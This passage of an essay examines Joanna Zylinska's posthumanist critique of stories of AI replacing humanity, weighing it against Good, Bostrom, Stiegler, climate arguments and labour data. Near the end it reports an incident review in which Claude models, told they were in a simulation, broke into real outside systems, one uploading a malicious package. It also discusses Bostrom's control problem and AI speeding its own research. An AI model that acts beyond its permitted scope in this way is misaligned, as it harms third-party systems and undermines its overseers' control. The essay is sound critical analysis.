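Carrigan shares the worry, though he isn't much of a humanist. As the title of his *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood* indicates, he fears that lawyers for AI companies could find posthumanist arguments useful. Yet he doesn't want to return to a humanism based on individual abilities. He follows the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, who argues that such a humanism will have to keep narrowing its claims as machines acquire those abilities. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum's view seems vulnerable to this objection. The Nation (2026) reports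 that she lists creativity, empathy and complex reasoning among the things AI struggles with, and expects that "uniquely human traits" will never be fully replaced. Complex reasoning already looks like a poor choice for that list. In *After AI Art*, Zylinska proposes that we stop searching artworks for proof of human uniqueness and instead ask which activities people value, a question that remains relevant however much AI improves.

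Zylinska's description of humans as robotic is harder to defend, because if the pilot fired robotically, he has an excuse. *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026) suggests that such excuses appeal to many people because seeing themselves as machines relieves them of the burden of self-determination, much as religion used to.

Zylinska still holds humans ethically accountable, and in *Bio-AI* (2025) she draws on Emmanuel Levinas to explain why. For Levinas, responsibility begins when another being confronts me and demands a response, before I have chosen any principles. It therefore doesn't depend on my being self-contained or fully in control. The pilot has to answer for the people below him, however mechanically he acted. Zylinska extends this responsibility to nonhuman life, which Levinas did not. She accepts that the demands will conflict and that the best one can do is limit the harm.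 She contrasts this with "AI ethics", which she sees as a technocratic promise to resolve every bias and conflict.

This is a good answer to the charge that she excuses people from responsibility, but it is less help in deciding which people are responsible. She told Pacovsky about a British university that wanted her passport before it would pay her, and had handed the check to a privately owned automated platform. She objected to the "inhumane" process, not the nonhuman camera. Nobody can contest or appeal the decisions, and the process tends to affect the most vulnerable. If the platform had rejected her, a tribunal would have had to decide whether the university, the platform's owner or the engineers were at fault, and Levinas's idea of infinite responsibility gives little help in dividing it among them.

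Zylinska wanted the platform to offer a right of appeal, which supporters of human-centred AI also want. Even the word "inhumane" relies on some idea of how humans ought to be treated. She can accept this and keep her premise that humans and tools have been entangled from the start. The law treats people differently from the day they turn eighteen, though nobody thinks their nature changes that day. It could likewise hold people and companies responsible, but never software, even if her premise is true.

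Carrigan (2023), in *Ontological and cultural humanism*, distinguishes ontological humanism, which holds that humans have properties and powers of their own, from cultural humanism, which treats the category of the human as inviolable. Originary technicity counts against one form of ontological humanism, in which those powers owe nothing to technology. It doesn't show that people lack powers such as the ability to give reasons for what they did, or settle how much protection the category of the human deserves.

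### Humanism inside the machines

Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) want posthumanism to succeed, but *Humanism strikes back?* criticises how many posthumanists have welcomed AI because it unsettles humanist ideas. They think this enthusiasm overlooks how humanist much of the technology is. Posthumanists are used to finding agency in all kinds of matter, but Cadman and colleagues argue that technical development without human supervision is distinct and needs its own analysis. Without one, posthumanists may end up promoting products that strengthen the human-centred outlook they oppose.

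Van Dijk (2020), in *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously*, had already given designers a similar warning. He argues that AI technology carries a Cartesian logic, which divides the thinking mind from the physical world, and that this leads people to credit "smart" objects with human qualities. For example, a chatbot that says it understands how you feel presents itself as one self-contained mind talking to another, which is the picture of the human that Zylinska rejects.

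Zylinska is partly protected against this, since she criticizes both Big Tech and people who anthropomorphize AI. But in *Bio-AI* she also defends the huge AI installations of artists such as Refik Anadol, in which flowers and corals made of pixels flow across a wall while visitors sway in front of them. She calls the effect "data animism", and hopes that feeling alive in front of such a screen might lead people to take responsibility for the systems behind it. She concedes that the works use a lot of energy and can serve as publicity for technology companies, and that very few people are likely to go on to take that responsibility. If she is right, most visitors will simply enjoy the machines, which is close to what Cadman and colleagues fear.

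## Against stories of machines replacing or overtaking humanity

A replacement narrative is any story in which machines take over human work, surpass human intelligence or end the human species. In *AI Art*, Zylinska discusses three well-known writers of such stories, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that humans would merge with machines into a single disembodied intelligence and become immortal. Bostrom found this idea imprecise and too utopian. His *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines reach human-level intelligence and then quickly far surpass it.

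The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine". In a 1998 note about himself, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Kurzweil hopes for the future that Good came to dread, but Zylinska thinks both of them, like films about killer robots, picture the human as a "self-enclosed non-technological entity" at war with technology. She holds that humans came into being with technology, which would mean that no such entity ever existed.

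Zylinska's argument works better against some of her targets than others. Kurzweil calls technology the continuation of evolution by other means, which is close to her own premise. Her argument is stronger against his idea of a disembodied mind. If human thinking took shape through hands and tools, a mind running on better hardware without a body might not be the same mind.

Good's argument doesn't depend on humans ever having existed without technology. If a machine outdid every person at every intellectual task, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. People have used tools to make tools since the Stone Age, and Good only adds that at some point the process may no longer require people. In 1998 he despaired because of rivalry between states, which is a very human problem.

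Bostrom has a similar worry, the "control problem", which *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) describes as the difficulty of forming a rational plan to control something many magnitudes more intelligent than its makers. An engineer with a laptop and the support of her whole profession is thoroughly technological, but she could still lose to something that plans better than she does.

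Zylinska is right about the films, and about a lot of loose talk of "them" and "us". The philosopher Marco Pavanini (2024) supports her diagnosis, though not quite independently, since both work on Stiegler. But her diagnosis is about how people picture AI, so it doesn't refute arguments about whether they could control it.

### Fear of AI and the climate crisis

Zylinska also has a theory about why these stories returned when they did. *The End of Man, One More Time* (2018) connects prophecies about AI replacing "us" with the climate crisis, which she admits may seem "an odd link". In *AI Art* she goes further and writes that AI research looks like a "displacement activity". Biologists use this term for what an animal does when it is torn between two impulses, as when a fighting cock suddenly pecks at the ground. On her account, Silicon Valley turns to robots when confronted with a planetary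 emergency.

Zylinska's main evidence is the 2014 founding meeting of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Those present agreed that climate change, nuclear weapons and biotechnology deserved attention, but chose making AI safety research mainstream as their first major goal. Tegmark reasoned that climate change might wreak havoc in fifty to two hundred years, whereas many experts expected AI to have a greater impact within decades and perhaps to help with the climate. Zylinska replies that climate change is already affecting life on Earth, and that rising seas threaten the headquarters of Facebook and Google. She suspects that AI researchers simply find it "more fun to continue playing their computer game(s)".

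Zylinska has a point about Tegmark's dates. But the meeting only shows that some people ranked AI first, not that fear of AI drew attention away from the climate. To show that, we would need to know, for example, whether the institute's donors would otherwise have paid for flood defences, or whether people who read about dangerous AI then care less about emissions. She doesn't offer evidence of this kind, and she says she isn't accusing researchers of climate denial.

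Even if Zylinska is right about the motive, the danger could still be real. Someone may worry about a lump in his neck partly to avoid thinking about his debts, but he should still see a doctor.

The claim also fits less well now than it did in 2020. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk, mentions a speech to the European Parliament that echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". The fear has therefore spread well beyond investors in California. In *Bio-AI*, Zylinska also counts AI's consumption of resources among the ways it affects the survival of the planet. Anyone who objects to a data centre's electricity use is worrying about AI and the climate at once, so the two compete for attention less than she suggested.

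### Who counts as "we"

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge warned that "we" were not thinking enough about how AI might fail. Zylinska noticed that this "we" makes all of humanity both the culprit and the victim. She had already argued in *The End of Man* (2018) that the hero of such stories is a particular person, the "White Christian Man", who presents himself as the whole species.

In the books and speeches Zylinska discusses, the end of man amounts to an upgrade, and she calls the latest version of him "Project Man 2.0". The historian Yuval Noah Harari reports on investors who treat death as a "technical glitch" that enough money will fix. Elon Musk offers Mars as an alternative, where he hoped to settle a million people within forty to a hundred years. Zylinska describes the rockets in his 2016 presentation as "space porn". These futures bother her because they change so little.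 Man gets new organs or a new planet, but he is still a separate individual who owes nothing to anyone.

Her best example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wanted humans to leave Earth and whom the public admired as a pure mind. She draws on Hélène Mialet's study of the computer, voice synthesiser, assistants and nurses that made his work possible. Mialet treats him as an extreme case, since other great scientists also relied on instruments, secretaries, cleaners and wives. Originary technicity is useful here because a reader who accepts it will expect such support and look for it. But the reader would still need historical research to learn that the secretaries and wives were women whom histories of science tended to leave out.

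Discussing race and wealth, Zylinska told Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann that catastrophe reaches different people at different times and in different forms, and that many groups have already lived through an apocalypse. Her point plainly holds for peoples whom colonists killed or drove from their land, but less clearly for extinction, one of the few events that would happen to everyone.

The decision to run that risk would still be unequal, because a small number of people at a few companies choose which systems to build, and billions of others would share the consequences without having had any say. Saying that "we" are gambling with AI hides this. Zylinska is right to criticize the pronoun here, but her criticism gives people who fear extinction another reason to object to what the companies are doing.

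### Workers behind the machine and workers without jobs

In *AI Art*, Zylinska says that machines "surely can" replace artists or teachers. A program can make pictures that sell, and a university can use old material to put together an online course that is good enough for a while. She would rather ask whose interests this serves, who gets paid, and "who can afford to be creative, where, when and for how long".

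In her film *View from the Window*, Zylinska applies these questions to a particular labour market. She made it from pictures taken by a hundred Mechanical Turk workers. Anyone in a room without a window had to go to the nearest room with one, and all the workers had to make their pictures beautiful by their own standards. She paid an hourly rate of twice the US living wage, and workers took up all the tasks almost immediately. She admits that this hardly relieved world poverty, since each task took only a minute or two.

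The title refers to a photograph that Nicéphore Niépce took from his country house in France in 1826 or 1827. The exposure lasted eight hours, so sunlight falls on both sides of the buildings, a view nobody could have seen. Zylinska's film likewise shows what the platform's customers don't normally see.

These workers also helped make AI. In 2007, a team under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began using Mechanical Turk to label photographs for ImageNet, a database for training computers to recognize objects. About 50,000 workers labelled the pictures. ImageNet grew to some 14 million images and became the leading training set for computer vision. Zylinska quotes an *Atlantic* article by Alana Semuels about the pay for this kind of work. A study of 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers found a median wage of about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum of $7.25.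 The minimum didn't apply to them because they counted as independent contractors.

In this case, the story of machines replacing humans leaves out the humans who trained the machines and the competition among workers. Zylinska told Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann that people in fairly middle-class jobs live with the threat that someone else on a platform will do the same work faster and for less. She wanted fair pay and boundaries between work and leisure for them, and didn't want to defend them by claiming that humans create better than machines.

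By 2024, in *After AI Art*, she was writing that generative AI was replacing human labour in several creative sectors. How far this has happened across the economy is still unclear. In an August 2026 study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

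Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

These results fit Zylinska's question better than the question of whether machines are replacing humanity. Researchers didn't find that humans in general were losing their place, and where they did find an effect, it fell on people starting their careers. But originary technicity didn't predict this, since the premise would be just as true if mainly older workers had lost their jobs to AI, or if nobody had.

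### From future catastrophe to present harm

In *Bio-AI*, Zylinska argues that the danger from AI is present now. She writes that AI "does not threaten human autonomy in some dystopian, science-fictional future", because it already affects which lives are liveable by using resources, collecting data and changing social and economic relations. She borrows the term "necropolitics" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who uses it to describe the power of states and companies to determine who may live and who must die. Mbembe was not writing specifically about AI, but Zylinska extends his idea to predictive policing and automated government. She also contrasts research into postponing death, which mainly benefits the very rich, with the neglect of poor communities threatened by rising seas.

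Necropolitics is a strong term for some of these uses of AI. Predictive policing can get people arrested or shot, but a company that collects data on someone's shopping doesn't decide whether they live. Using one term for both makes it harder to see which uses of AI are deadly.

The contrast between present and future is also too sharp. A program that wrongly accuses people of fraud today is no reassurance about what a more capable system will do in ten years. It may even be a reason for more concern, if the officials who failed to correct it will also be responsible for the later system. Zylinska comes close to accepting this early in the same article, where she lists "the threat of human extinction" among justifiable concerns, although she doesn't say whether AI would be the cause. She also rejects accounts of AI as either liberating or dystopian, and observes that humanities scholars more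 often choose the dystopian one.

In her interview with Milani, published in May 2026, Zylinska discusses how people tell such stories. She returns to the "apocalypse habit", the theologian Catherine Keller's phrase for the tendency to treat every period of instability as the end. She thinks talk of collapse has since displaced talk of apocalypse. Stories of apocalypse frightened people but included the promise of something better to follow, while talk of collapse sounds sober and scientific and mostly leaves people anxious, tired and resigned. Her film */collapse* (2026) explores this mood through the Reddit forum of the same name. She objects that both kinds of story treat the future as already fixed, which leaves people nothing to decide.

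The objection works well against Good's note of 1998, which compares people to lemmings. It works less well against Bostrom, who writes about the challenge "whether we succeed or fail" and clearly hopes for success. Most people who publish warnings do so because they think someone might act on them. A forecaster who gives disaster a 10 per cent chance may be badly wrong, but is not claiming that the future is fixed.

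Zylinska is funniest, and I think most persuasive, when she discusses the rich men who expect to escape. She told Milani that they treat death as a fault that more data, computing power and money will fix, and that they are trying "to save themselves alone".

 This criticism is about wealth and vanity, and it would hold even if they were right about the machines.

### Whether a tool can escape its makers

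Zylinska accepts that AI could be dangerous. In *AI Art*, she allows that AI may become more intelligent than humans and that intelligent machines may "eventually pose a threat to the human species". In *After AI Art*, she writes that there are "no guarantees" that AI's results will be creative rather than destructive, and that rising to the challenge of AI may have to become an uprising.

Zylinska is right to make these concessions, because her premise doesn't rule out the danger. Fire, one of her own examples of a technology that humans developed alongside, still burns down houses. Parasites evolve together with their hosts and sometimes kill them. Humans and tools have shaped each other up to now, but that long history doesn't show that people will be able to control the next tool.

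Dependence may even make things worse. A fault in pumping software is no threat to a town that has always drawn its water by hand, but a town that relies on the software and has forgotten where its wells are can't simply switch it off. If humans are as entangled with technology as Zylinska says, they are in the position of the second town.

In 2020 Zylinska thought any discussion of AI's threat to humanity was "mainly speculation at this point", partly because nobody had built a general AI. She repeated the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that he doesn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Her view was reasonable at the time, but there is now more evidence to consider.

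*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

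Zylinska could fairly point out that people set these tasks and made the configuration error, so this was not an attack by an alien machine. But the models entered systems that nobody had meant them to enter while pursuing their assigned tasks. This shows that models can act on the real world in ways their makers did not intend, although extinction is a long way from this and remains a forecast.

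A second report bears on Good's argument about machines that design machines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. AI is therefore now helping to build its successors, which was only hypothetical when Good made his argument in 1965. People still direct the research, though, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to everything else.

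Stiegler shows that someone can accept Zylinska's premise and still be alarmed by automation. In *Automatic Society* (published in French in 2015), he treats every technology as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word meaning both poison and remedy, which Derrida had discussed in his reading of Plato. If people keep part of their knowledge in tools, a change of tools can take that knowledge away from them. A weaver may lose her craft when a mechanical loom takes over the skilled work, even if her wages stay the same. Stiegler called this loss proletarianization, and thought that algorithms were now doing the same to professionals and decision-makers, partly by working faster than anyone can deliberate.

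Stiegler expected automation to destroy many paid jobs, and he proposed an income for people who develop and share knowledge, modelled on the French scheme that supports performing artists between jobs. He did not need to assume that humans were complete before technology. In his view, a bad tool can do more harm to people who rely on tools for their memory and skill than it would to self-sufficient people.
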